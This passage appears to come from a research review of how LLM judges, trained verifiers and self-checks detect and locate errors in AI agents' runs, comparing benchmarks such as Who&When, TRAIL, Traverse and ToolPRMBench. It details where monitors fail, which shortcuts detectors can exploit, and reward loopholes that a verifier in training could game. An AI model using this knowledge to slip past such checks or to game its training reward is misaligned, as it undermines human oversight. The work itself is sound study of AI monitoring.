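In English, both Gemini 3 models came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.4's 72.4%, and the small Qwen3-8B reached 66.6%. Models answered "uncertain" on at most 2.2% of agent runs, so the half credit for that answer hardly affects these scores.

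In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6% and Qwen3-8B scored 54.9%. The other 12 models, including GPT-5.4, scored between 45.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing.

The data may partly explain the gap. People who inspected a sample accepted 84% of the planted changes in Chinese runs as valid, compared with 92% in English. However, bad labels at that rate would lower a perfect judge's score by only about eight points. The Chinese runs also come from different datasets, so the gap doesn't establish that the language itself makes the models worse at judging.

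Qiu and colleagues found that web search improved detection on factual passages. But search would rarely help with an error like the misread ID, because the evidence needed to catch it is already in the run.

### Naming the step that went wrong

A developer who wants to fix an agent needs to know where its run went wrong. AgentHallu takes its definition of the responsible step, the earliest one whose correction would have rescued the run, from Who&When. Write *y* for the run's answer and *y*\* for the correct one. Let *y*⁽ᵗ⁾ be the answer the run would have reached if someone had replaced step *t* with a correct step and the later steps had followed from it. The responsible step is then

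$$t^* = \min\{\, t : y \neq y^* \ \text{and} \ y^{(t)} = y^* \,\}$$

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, work through an example from Who&When in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings share. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* and put the next film on the list, *Wonder Woman 1984*, in the top ten. The answer at step 19 was therefore five instead of six, and the step responsible for the error is 16.

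This definition depends on what would have happened in a different run, which the annotators judged by reading, so they could disagree. On AgentHallu, they initially agreed on the step in 78% of cases. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in AgentHallu's main test, at 41.1%, and GPT-5 scored 32.7%. Gemini's lead seems to come entirely from flagging more runs. If a missed run counts as a wrong step, both models named the right step in 51% of the faulty runs they flagged. GPT-5 reached 42.7% when it received the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error. That is above the 41.1% that Liu and colleagues give as the best result, but it took more than three times as many tokens.

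Liu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on tool-use errors, with 19.4% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6%, and GPT-5 scored 4.9% (5 of 103 runs), below the 7.2% for random guessing. They write that the best model's accuracy was 11.6%, but their table shows that this is the average of the five proprietary models.

It isn't obvious why tool use is so hard to judge. The annotators agreed on the faulty step more often for tool-calling tasks (85%) than for any other kind, so the labels don't look unusually ambiguous. But the annotators shared a convention about which step to blame, and a judge may not know it. In about a third of the tool-use errors, the agent failed to make a call it should have made. A judge who doesn't know the convention might blame either the step where the call should have come or the step where the agent gave up.

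*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) provides some evidence that conventions about omissions matter. On one set of retail tasks with many omissions, a rule that always names the last step is right 96% of the time. Telling a judge that the decisive step is the point where the agent gives up raised its accuracy to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another, but the last-step rule was more accurate on both. These conventions can't explain all of the AgentHallu result, however, because judges also did poorly on wrong arguments and unnecessary calls.

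### GPT-4o judging teams of GPT-4o agents

Who&When comes closest to testing a self-check. It has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of them from GPT-4o agents, and the other, Magentic-One, is hand-built.

Zhang and colleagues prompted the judge in three ways. It read the whole run at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the run contained the error. The step-by-step method had the best overall accuracy, 14.2%, which is an average of four very different results. When the judge knew the correct answer to the task, this method scored 25.5% on the GPT-4o teams and 7.0% on Magentic-One.

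A model checking its own work doesn't know the correct answer. When GPT-4o judged the GPT-4o teams without that answer, the three methods scored between 13.5% and 16.6%, below the 19.1% for random guessing. These scores measure only how well GPT-4o could locate an error, because every run in Who&When failed. Rahman and colleagues later built Traverse, a benchmark that mixes 885 failed runs with 538 successful ones. GPT-4o judged in a new conversation, and Zhang and colleagues didn't have other models judge the same GPT-4o teams, so we can't tell whether reading work by the same model put it at a disadvantage.

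The newest scores on Who&When come from Deng and colleagues, who tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max in October 2026. Their own method, DeFA, has the model map which later steps use the results of earlier ones, and then trace suspicious steps through that map. They also tested 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark with planted errors. The table gives the range over the three models for naming the exact step:

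| Method | Who&When (natural errors) | Who&When Pro (planted errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| One step at a time | 22–27% | 66–72% |
| Repeated halving | 32–38% | 64–70% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 76–80% |

On Who&When, the best method was about three times as accurate as having the same models read the whole run at once. Many of the errors from reading the whole run were near misses, with GLM-5.2 naming the exact step in 17.9% of runs but coming within one step in 46.7%. Coming that close may often be good enough for someone debugging an agent, and exact-step accuracy seems to overstate how badly the model misread the run.

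A judge model's activations may also contain information about an error that its prompted answer leaves out. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) compares prompting with probes trained on the judge's internal activations. On one set of runs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the step that caused the failure 14.3% of the time with the best prompt, while a probe on the same model reached 47.6%. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples, and it may have partly learned where in a run errors tend to occur.

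### Finding every error in a run

TRAIL is more demanding because the judge has to find all the errors in a run and assign each to one of 21 categories. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs. Formatting errors and ignored instructions, which are not hallucinations, make up 42% of the total, partly because the researchers gave the software agent extra rules to provoke mistakes. In one error that does count as a hallucination, an agent stated, without looking any further, that a variable didn't seem to contain file paths.

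In 2025 the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found both the location and the category of 18% of the errors in research tasks and 5% of those in software tasks. (The 11% that Deshpande and colleagues report is the average of the two.) Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, report the newest scores, from October 2026. They ran the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol with TRAIL's single-pass judging method and also inside Sauron, a system they designed for checking agents' work:

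| Judge | Research tasks: location | Research tasks: location and category | Software tasks: location | Software tasks: location and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single pass (2025) | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, single pass (2026) | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol inside Sauron (2026) | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

The 2025 row is only roughly comparable because its scoring differed slightly, but the lack of progress in single-pass judging is striking. Changing the method made far more difference than a year and a half of model improvements.

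In Sauron, one copy of the model acts as an investigator, retrieving small parts of the run as needed and making specific claims about what they contain. A separate check compares each claim with its source, and the system accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it. Sauron needs no special training, but it is a dedicated detector in the sense that its purpose is to find errors.

The two measures in the table don't penalise false alarms, so a system could do well on them by flagging more. F1 for the error categories does penalise false alarms, and it also rose, from 0.46 to 0.53 on research tasks and from 0.47 to 0.68 on software tasks, so more flagging doesn't fully explain the improvement. The extra accuracy came at roughly twice the cost, $841 instead of $405.

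Sanayei and colleagues also tested what Sauron's parts contribute, on tasks where a judge could see both the record of a run and the files and data the agent left behind. On these tasks, access to the record mattered much more than the separate check of claims. Without the record, Sauron's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81, while turning off the separate check lowered it by only 0.03. Putting the entire record in the model's context instead of letting the model search it made almost no difference to accuracy but tripled the cost.

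### Planted errors and natural ones

The same three models with the same prompts were two to nearly five times as accurate on Who&When Pro as on Who&When. The benchmarks contain different kinds of runs, and Who&When Pro sometimes accepts more than one answer, but the gap is so large that planted errors are probably easier to locate than natural ones. The HALUCHECK results are consistent with this. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right turn in 76% of the faulty English runs it flagged, and GPT-5.4 did so in 73%, compared with 51% for older models on AgentHallu's natural errors.

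Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planted errors can be easy to detect, apparently because of how the altered steps are worded. They built a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, so it can't notice when one step contradicts another. In 311 text-game runs from Who&When Pro, the classifier found every planted error, while GPT-4.1 found 59%.

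On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier scored 66% on planted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but only 20% on natural errors, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1. Most of the planted errors were in different kinds of tasks from the natural ones, so the type of task may explain part of the reversal. The reversal is still a good reason not to choose a detector by its score on planted errors alone.

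Xu and Gao did not examine HALUCHECK, but its modest scores suggest that prompted judges gain little from such clues. A detector trained on planted errors is more likely to learn the clues, which would fit Qiu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on their data did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks.

Qiu and colleagues report a strong correlation with natural errors, but for English agent runs it holds for only some measures. Across their 14 models, the correlation between scores on HALUCHECK and AgentHallu was 0.87 for recall and 0.69 for F1, but only 0.17 (not statistically significant) for accuracy, the measure behind the 72.4%. The recall correlation is also weaker support than it looks, because a model that flags runs readily will have high recall on both benchmarks whether or not it can tell faulty runs from sound ones. They did not run a corresponding test for the Chinese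 agent runs.

The two benchmarks also differ in which errors are hard. On HALUCHECK, the models caught on average 82% of planted tool-use errors and 73% of planning errors, but on AgentHallu, tool-use errors were by far the hardest to locate. A planted tool error is often a wrong argument that contradicts the user's request, while natural tool errors include calls that the agent never made.

### Judges and self-checks on the same measure

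Do models do worse when they check their own work? AgentHallu and the September 2026 study of terminal agents by Luo and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because both give enough detail to work out how many faulty items a check caught and how many sound ones it passed:

| Check | Faulty items caught | Sound items passed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 judging AgentHallu runs | 64% | 83% | 73% |
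| Gemini 2.5 Pro judging AgentHallu runs | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| Ten terminal agents checking their own first solutions | 61% | 90% | 76% |

GPT-5.4's 72.4% on HALUCHECK can be compared almost directly with the last column, since half of its runs are faulty. The self-checks look no worse than the outside judges, but this doesn't mean that agents check their own work as well as other models would. The terminal agents could run their programs, while the judges could only read, and Liu and colleagues had removed the runs on which judges agreed.

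A judge's score could overestimate or underestimate how well the same model would check its own work. It could be an overestimate because the judge reads the run in a new conversation, where models are less lenient, as Khullar and colleagues found with code patches. A model checking its own work is also likely to have the same gaps in knowledge that caused its errors. The score could be an underestimate because an agent that is still running can test its program again or reopen a file. The difficulty of reading a long run is the part of the results that applies best to self-checking. A generator that rereads its run without collecting new evidence faces the same task as the judge, and nothing in these results suggests that it would find the task easier.

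A direct test would have several models judge the same runs, including the model that produced them. AgentHallu has the data for a small version of this test, since GPT-5 produced 55 of the runs that it and the other 12 models judged. Liu and colleagues don't report results for those runs separately. With only 55 runs, a difference of less than about 12 points between GPT-5's accuracy on its own runs and on the others could easily be due to chance.

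## Trained verifiers tested on agent runs

In those benchmarks, only a prompt defined what the judges should count as an error. A trained verifier learns this from labelled runs, often thousands of them, and because it does only one task, it can be far smaller than the models it is compared with. Results so far are mixed. Some trained verifiers do well on the kind of run they were trained on, others seem to do worse than a prompted model, and hardly any of the comparisons are fair.

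### Six prompted judges on long runs

Rahman and colleagues trained a verifier called Scout after finding that prompted judges were poor at locating mistakes. They gave six judges the runs in Traverse and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step was right. They also used the answer as a verdict on the whole run, counting any step number as a flag.

None of the six had produced the software or terminal runs, and all six are older than the strongest models of December 2026. The share of sound runs flagged, in the table below, follows from the precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues report:

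| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: faulty runs flagged | Software: sound runs flagged | Terminal: exact step | Terminal: faulty runs flagged | Terminal: sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 71% | 48% | 29.9% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 62% | 34% | 32.2% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 32% | 17% | 24.6% | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 82% | 55% | 32.3% | 98% | 80% |
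| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 66% | 39% | 27.7% | 92% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 74% | 55% | 22.7% | 84% | 62% |

No judge named the exact step in more than a third of the faulty runs, but many came close to it. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in 49% of faulty software runs. Claude Opus 4.6 named the exact step in only 7.2%, mostly because it passed so many faulty runs as correct. When it did flag a faulty software run, it named the right step 23% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

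Rahman and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as having opposite biases. This is true on software tasks, where GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the sound runs and Claude Opus 4.6 missed two thirds of the faulty ones. The contrast mostly disappears on terminal tasks, where all six judges caught most of the faulty runs but also flagged at least half of the sound ones.

They also conclude that failures are much easier to detect in terminal runs, where the best F1 is 88%, than in software runs, where it is 70%. Most of that difference arises because 75% of the terminal runs in Traverse are faulty, compared with 51% of the software runs. Flagging every run would give an F1 of 86% on terminal runs and 68% on software runs, and the best judge beats those scores by only about two points. The average of the share of faulty runs caught and the share of sound runs passed is 57% to 64%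 on software runs and 59% to 71% on terminal runs, compared with 50% for guessing on either.

The judges did better on the science runs, where GPT-5.5 named the exact step 63% of the time. These runs are much shorter, and only 38 of them are faulty, with an average of 12 steps. Annotators were told to check each step independently, but they could see suggestions from LLM judges, which may have moved their labels slightly towards what such judges tend to find. GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini judges were among the eight models that produced the science runs, so each reviewed some of its own work, but there are no separate scores for those runs.

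### How Scout learned to judge steps

Scout is a version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. It reads a whole run, reasons about each step in turn and labels it correct or incorrect. The first step it labels incorrect is its prediction of where the run went wrong.

Scout trained on 1,904 of the 2,416 terminal and software runs in the corpus behind Traverse. About 45% of the 2,416 runs contained a mistake, but only 9% of their 74,739 steps were wrong. Training excluded the science runs, so they could later be used to test Scout on an unfamiliar kind of task.

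The labels said which steps were wrong but not why. Rahman and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it write an analysis that led to those labels. If its verdicts didn't match the labels exactly, it had to try again. Gemini 3 Flash is a weak judge on its own, scoring 12.1% on software runs, but here it had the answers. This method is a cheap way to produce explanations, but it doesn't guarantee good ones, because a model given the verdict can reach it by bad reasoning.

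In the first training stage, supervised fine-tuning, Scout learned to reproduce these analyses, which taught it their format and the basics of going through a run step by step.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Scout wrote four analyses of each run and received rewards for verdicts that matched the labels. GRPO compared the four rewards, and training made the higher-reward analyses more likely and the lower-reward ones less likely.

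### A reward for finding mistakes without crying wolf

The choice of reward matters because most steps are correct. If Scout were rewarded only when every label was right, a single wrong label in a 30-step run would cancel the reward, and Scout would rarely learn from its attempts.

Another option is to average two recalls: *R_c*, the share of correct steps that Scout passes, and *R_i*, the share of incorrect steps that it flags. Take a faulty run with 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones:

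| Scout's analysis | *R_c* | *R_i* | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every step | 27/27 | 0/3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags every step | 0/27 | 3/3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Finds one mistake, with nine false alarms | 18/27 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Finds two mistakes, with three false alarms | 24/27 | 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, a clumsy attempt that finds one real mistake scores no higher than passing everything, so training does not reinforce looking for mistakes at that stage. With the product, the clumsy attempt scores above zero and passing everything scores zero, so Scout can improve from there.

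The full reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V$$

where *V* is 1 if the verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. On a faulty run, *R*_step is the product *R_c* × *R_i*. A sound run has no mistakes to find, so *R*_step is 1 if Scout passes every step and 0 if it flags any. The *V* term helps early in training, when all four analyses of a faulty run may miss every mistake. Their products would all be zero, and GRPO can't learn from a group of equal rewards.

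Rahman and colleagues liken the way the average can mislead to the over-flagging they found in the judges. But passing everything is the opposite fault, which Claude Opus 4.6 showed on software runs.

With the product alone, a verifier could still average 0.25 on faulty runs by flagging half of the steps at random. The rule for sound runs closes this loophole, because a single false alarm there loses the entire reward. That rule in turn favours flagging nothing, especially since about 55% of the runs are sound. But GRPO compares an analysis only with others of the same run, and on a faulty run, passing every step always earns less than finding a real mistake.

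### What is known about Scout's accuracy

Rahman and colleagues tested Scout on 258 runs not used in its training, 133 of them faulty. They report that it located the first mistake more accurately than much larger general-purpose models and balanced misses and false alarms better. They also report that its skill carried over to the science runs.

These claims are less well documented than the judges' weaknesses. The tables of localisation and detection scores list only the six judges, and they cover all of Traverse instead of the 258 test runs. Those scores can't replace the missing comparison with Scout, because Traverse comes from the same corpus as Scout's training data and the test set has a different mix of runs. The tabulated results for Scout cover a different use, picking the best of several attempts at a task, and there it raised the share of tasks that agents solved.

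The claim is still plausible. Deciding which step was the first mistake depends partly on convention, and Scout was trained on 1,904 runs in which annotators had applied theirs, whereas the judges had a paragraph of instructions. But that advantage may shrink when a developer defines the first mistake differently. The test set is also uneven, with 207 terminal runs and only 51 software runs. On the science tasks, the result on a single faulty run changes the localisation score by 2.6 points.

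### Learning from test results

Labelling steps by hand limits how much training data a verifier can have. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, avoided this by judging only whether a coding agent's run resolved its assigned issue, which unit tests can check automatically. They trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier on about 119,000 runs. It reads the record of a run and writes an explanation followed by a yes-or-no verdict.

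Qwen3-Coder-480B generated all the runs, using the OpenHands agent framework. Hu and Chong left out runs longer than 64,000 tokens and runs that ended without a submitted patch. They then set aside a random fifth of the issues, with all their runs, as the test set.

The training again had two stages. For the first, Hu and Chong paired a successful and a failed run on the same issue and had GPT-5.5 compare them, describing what each run did, what kinds of mistakes it contained and why it succeeded or failed. Because the finished verifier receives only one run at a time, they rewrote these comparisons as analyses of single runs, then trained the verifier to imitate 10,390 of these analyses.

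In the second stage, the verifier wrote its own analyses of the remaining training runs. It earned +1 if its verdict agreed with the unit tests and −1 if it didn't. The training data for this stage contained equal numbers of successful and failed runs, so always giving the same verdict would earn an average of zero. On 128 processors, the first stage took about 15 hours and the second took about 533.

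The only baseline is Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model the verifier was trained from. On 43,445 test runs, accuracy rose from 57% for that model to 66% after the first training stage and 78% after the second. But 66% of the test runs were successful, so passing every run would also have scored 66%. The starting model scored lower because it gave no usable verdict on about one run in seven. It flagged only 68 runs and passed the rest.

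The second stage made the verifier much less prone to false alarms and only slightly better at catching failures. After the first stage, it caught 62% of the failed runs and passed 67% of the successful ones. After the second, it caught 64% and passed 85%. Its results also varied a good deal between the three collections that the issues came from:

| Source of the issues | Test runs | Accuracy if every run passes | Accuracy of the verifier | Failed runs caught | Successful runs passed |
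|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 5,846 | 68% | 62% | 52% | 67% |
| SWE-Rebench | 11,872 | 65% | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| SWE-Smith | 25,727 | 66% | 82% | 61% | 92% |
| All | 43,445 | 66% | 78% | 64% | 85% |

On R2E-Gym, the verifier was less accurate than passing everything would have been. Hu and Chong suggest this was because it had less training data from that source. If so, even a very large training set may not help much with kinds of issues that are rare in it.

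The test data is also fairly close to the training data. Hu and Chong split the data by issue, not by repository, so the test issues are new but many probably concern code bases that the verifier saw in training. The generator and agent framework are also the same as in training. Nobody has yet checked whether the explanations are right. Hu and Chong leave that and a comparison with frontier models to future work.

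The ten terminal agents of Luo and colleagues caught 61% of their own faulty first solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones. These rates are similar to the verifier's 64% and 85%, but the two sets of errors differ. The terminal figures cover the first complete solution, before the agent had reacted to its checks. The coding runs all ended with a submitted patch, which roughly means that the agent considered the work finished. The errors in the failed runs are therefore mostly ones that the agent's own checks had missed or that it had given up on.

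The verifier flagged 64% of the failed runs, which suggests that a verifier that only reads the record can catch many errors that the agent's own testing missed. It also wrongly flagged 15% of the successful runs. Overall, 66% of runs were successful, compared with 82% of the runs the verifier passed.

### Choosing between two tool calls

A verifier can also work during a run, scoring each possible next step before the agent takes it. Researchers call such a verifier a process reward model. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests these models on 984 decisions from four existing tool-use benchmarks. Each item gives the history so far, descriptions of the tools, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. The model must pick the correct action, so guessing scores 50%.

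The wrong actions came from two sources. In some cases, a model followed a known correct run up to a certain step and then chose the next action itself, which counted as wrong if it differed from the action in the correct run. In others, an agent attempted the whole task and failed, and an LLM with access to a reference solution identified the first wrong step and proposed a correction.

In one item, the agent has found some test files and must copy them to another folder. The wrong action passes file paths to the copy command. That would work on most computers, but this tool only accepts files in the current folder, so the correct action is to change folders first. Choosing correctly depends more on reading the tool's description carefully than on general skill.

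Li and colleagues trained three verifiers from Qwen3-4B on part of the data from two of the benchmarks, BFCL and ToolSandbox, and tested them on all four. The table shows the share of correct choices for two of them and four untrained models:

| Model | GTA (not in training) | ToolTalk (not in training) | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
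| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate the labels | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |

The best trained verifier has the highest average, but its entire lead comes from BFCL. On the other three benchmarks it averages 76%, while the large general-purpose models average 84% to 85%.

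Oddly, all three large models score below 50% on BFCL. If they merely found the items hard, they would score close to 50%, so they must be preferring the option that the benchmark counts as wrong. They may be missing peculiarities of the tools that the trained verifier has learned, as in the copying example, or some of the labels may be wrong.

The way Li and colleagues filtered the labels makes this harder to settle. They asked GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash whether the supposedly correct action really was better, kept the items on which all three agreed, and had people check some of those with split votes. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were then tested on the filtered items. If they had approved most of the BFCL items during filtering, they should have scored well above 50% on them, but they didn't. Either many of those items had split votes, or the models judged the same pair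 differently when the question changed. People agreed with the filtered labels in 96 of 100 cases, but that sample covered all four benchmarks, not just BFCL.

The results on the two benchmarks left out of training are more informative. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the labels lowered its score on GTA from 63.5% to 38.1%. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning as well, as in the third verifier, also lowered its scores on both benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised its scores on both, but they stayed below those of all three large models.

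Training verifiers for a different task helped little. Li and colleagues also tested four process reward models that other researchers had built for maths or web browsing, and these averaged between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

Choosing between two actions is also easier than detecting an error. In this test, exactly one of the two is wrong, while a monitor watching an agent has to judge a single action that is probably fine. A high score doesn't show how many false alarms the same verifier would raise as a monitor.

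### Small classifiers against a judge that knew the answer

Badave and colleagues report the clearest published result against dedicated detectors, using industrial maintenance runs. A prompted judge reached an F1 of 0.855, well above the best of the three trained classifiers (0.59) and slightly above the 0.812 from flagging every run. The researchers conclude that classifiers trained on 225 runs can't match the general reasoning ability of a large prompted model.

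The comparison is much less even than that suggests, because the judge's prompt contained the expected answer to each question, which nobody would have when checking an agent's work in practice. In the Chiller 6 example, a judge with the expected answer could notice a mismatch without seeing that the tool had returned nothing. Badave and colleagues don't name the judge model and identify the six models behind the runs only by number, so readers also can't tell whether the judge was reviewing any of its own work.

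The human labels may also favour the judge. The reviewers were supposed to work blind, but their files included the judge's verdict, which they were told to ignore at first.

A more basic problem with the F1 scores is that the classifiers' can't come from the same set of runs as the judge's. Reviewers found hallucinations in 153 of 224 runs, which leaves 71 sound ones. The classifier that compares each step with the earlier ones has a recall of 64.3% and a precision of 50%. On the full set, that would mean about 98 correct flags and as many false alarms, which is more than the number of sound runs. The other two classifiers' scores are impossible on the full set for the same reason.

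Badave and colleagues don't describe how they divided the data for training and testing. They may have tested the classifiers on a smaller set with fewer hallucinations, or on individual steps. In either case, the classifiers' scores can't be fairly compared with the F1 of 0.812 for flagging every run, because that figure applies to a set in which 68% of the runs are faulty.

AUROC is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The best classifier's AUROC is 0.689. Badave and colleagues give none for the judge, but it can be calculated from the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. The judge caught 141 of the 153 hallucinated runs and passed only 35 of the 71 sound ones, so its AUROC is 0.71. By this measure, a small classifier came close to a judge that had the expected answer. The test sets were probably different and the classifier's may have been tiny, so this doesn't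 show that the two are equally good. But the similar AUROCs make the gap of nearly 0.3 in F1 poor evidence that training failed.

The judge found 78 of the 95 skipped steps and false claims of completion that reviewers had marked, but only 4 of 21 cases of faulty logic and 3 of 17 references to events that never happened in the run. Catching the last two types requires comparing distant steps. A good trained detector might catch more of them, but Badave and colleagues don't break down the classifiers' results by type, so it is unknown whether they did better.

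### A quality flag that may be a second verdict

Badave and colleagues found that one of the five yes-or-no quality flags that come with each run predicted hallucinations much better than any classifier. This flag, for clarity and justification, had an AUROC of 0.908. Hallucinations appeared in 94.3% of runs without the flag and 9.1% of runs with it. When the flag for verified results was missing too, the rate was 97.1%. They recommend using such flags as lightweight monitors that could stop an agent when the risk is high.

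That recommendation depends on where the flags come from. The only explanation given is that AssetOpsBench, the framework that ran the agents, produces them at the end of each run. If a model or a person assigns the flag after reading the whole run, perhaps knowing the expected answer, then judging the reasoning to be poorly justified is nearly the same as judging that it contains a hallucination. The 0.908 would then mostly measure agreement between two assessments of the same run.

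Other flags raise the same suspicion. Only 2.3% of runs marked as having completed the task contained a hallucination, but a program can't easily check an agent's answer to a maintenance question without having the correct answer. The abstract also describes the flags as available while the agent is working, but a flag that appears at the end comes too late to stop a run. The figure would be far more persuasive if the flag came from a simple automatic rule that Badave and colleagues had fixed in advance and tested on new runs.

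### Training on planted errors

Planting errors is another way to get plenty of labelled data. Qiu and colleagues used HALUCHECK to fine-tune two general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They took 5,000 examples each from the dataset's Chinese text, English text and English agent runs. Half of the examples were sound. The models had to answer yes or no and could not answer "uncertain". None of the training examples appeared in the test set.

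Both models became better at detecting, locating and correcting errors on HALUCHECK's own test set. When Qiu and colleagues tested them on other datasets, performance improved on C-Faith, a set of Chinese questions and answers, but fell on HaluEval, a similar set in English, and on the natural errors in AgentHallu.

The drop on AgentHallu fits the worry that planted errors contain clues that natural ones lack. The drop on HaluEval needs a further explanation, because LLMs wrote the false answers there too. Qiu and colleagues suspect that it comes from differences in the types of errors and the complexity of the context. A detector can apparently learn to spot errors produced by one method so well that it gets worse at spotting errors produced by another.

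Li and colleagues also inserted wrong actions into correct runs from GTA and ToolTalk and trained their verifiers on the altered runs. Scores on GTA rose by more than 22% in relative terms. On ToolTalk, one verifier improved slightly and the other got slightly worse. Training on planted errors therefore doesn't always help, even when the errors come from the same tasks as the test.

The fine-tuned HALUCHECK models were trained only by imitation, as were the verifiers that did worse on Li and colleagues' unfamiliar benchmarks. The one that improved there was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct verdict however the model reaches it. Scout and SWE-CRITIX both include a reinforcement learning stage. Such a stage may well help a verifier on unfamiliar runs, but two studies with different tasks and data are weak evidence for a general rule.

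### Self-checks and trained verifiers on the same runs

These five studies compared trained verifiers with general-purpose judges, untrained versions of the verifiers, or simple baselines. None compared a verifier with the agent's own check of the same runs, so their results don't show that a trained verifier is better than that check.

Rahman and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they also counted how often agents noticed their first mistake. But those agents weren't asked to look for mistakes, whereas Scout was told to examine every step and could read the whole run, including what went wrong later, which an agent can't see while it is still working.

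OpenHalDet's comparison of probes with self-evaluation is still the closest direct comparison, but it covers only single answers and tool calls. For whole runs, Hu and Chong's data would be a good starting point, because one open-weight model produced all 43,445 test runs and unit tests have already shown which succeeded. Researchers could ask that model to judge a sample of its own runs, once at the end of the original conversation and once in a new one, and compare its judgments with the verifier's.

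## What happens when a check's verdict is acted on

After a verifier flags a faulty run, someone or something still has to repair the work, start again, choose a different attempt or take over the task, and each of these can fail. Luo and colleagues' terminal agents, for example, repaired only about half of the errors that their own checks caught. Acting on a false alarm can also do damage, so a more accurate detector doesn't always lead to more solved tasks.

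### Interrupting an agent during a run

The most direct way to use a detector is to stop the agent when it seems to be going wrong. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a critic of 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to predict whether an agent would eventually fail, using 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at HotpotQA and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, although the 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks.

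When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per run. The table shows the share of tasks solved, using the best of four versions of the method for each agent. ALFWorld is a simulation of household chores, which the critic had not trained on:

| Agent | HotpotQA, alone | HotpotQA, with the critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with the critic |
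|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic helped no agent on HotpotQA and made one much worse. To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues use three rates: the share of tasks the agent fails on its own (*p*), the share of those failures that interruption rescues (*r*), and the share of successes that it ruins (*d*). The change in the success rate is

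$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). This is the same arithmetic as Yang and colleagues' formula for self-correction, with *r* for *CS* and *d* for 1 − *CL*.

In a trial with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and interruption rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. At those rates, interruption should help if the model fails more than 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, of the time, as it did here. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would rescue about 107 and ruin about 62. The full test showed a gain of at most 2.8 points. But Qwen solved only about five of the 50 tasks in each round of the trial, so 56% is a rough estimate. A trial this small can reveal that a critic is harmful but doesn't have enough data to measure a small benefit.

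Vasudev and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to how agents respond to interruption. Nearly all the losses on HotpotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. After one interruption, an agent often abandoned a correct answer and started searching, which triggered further interruptions.

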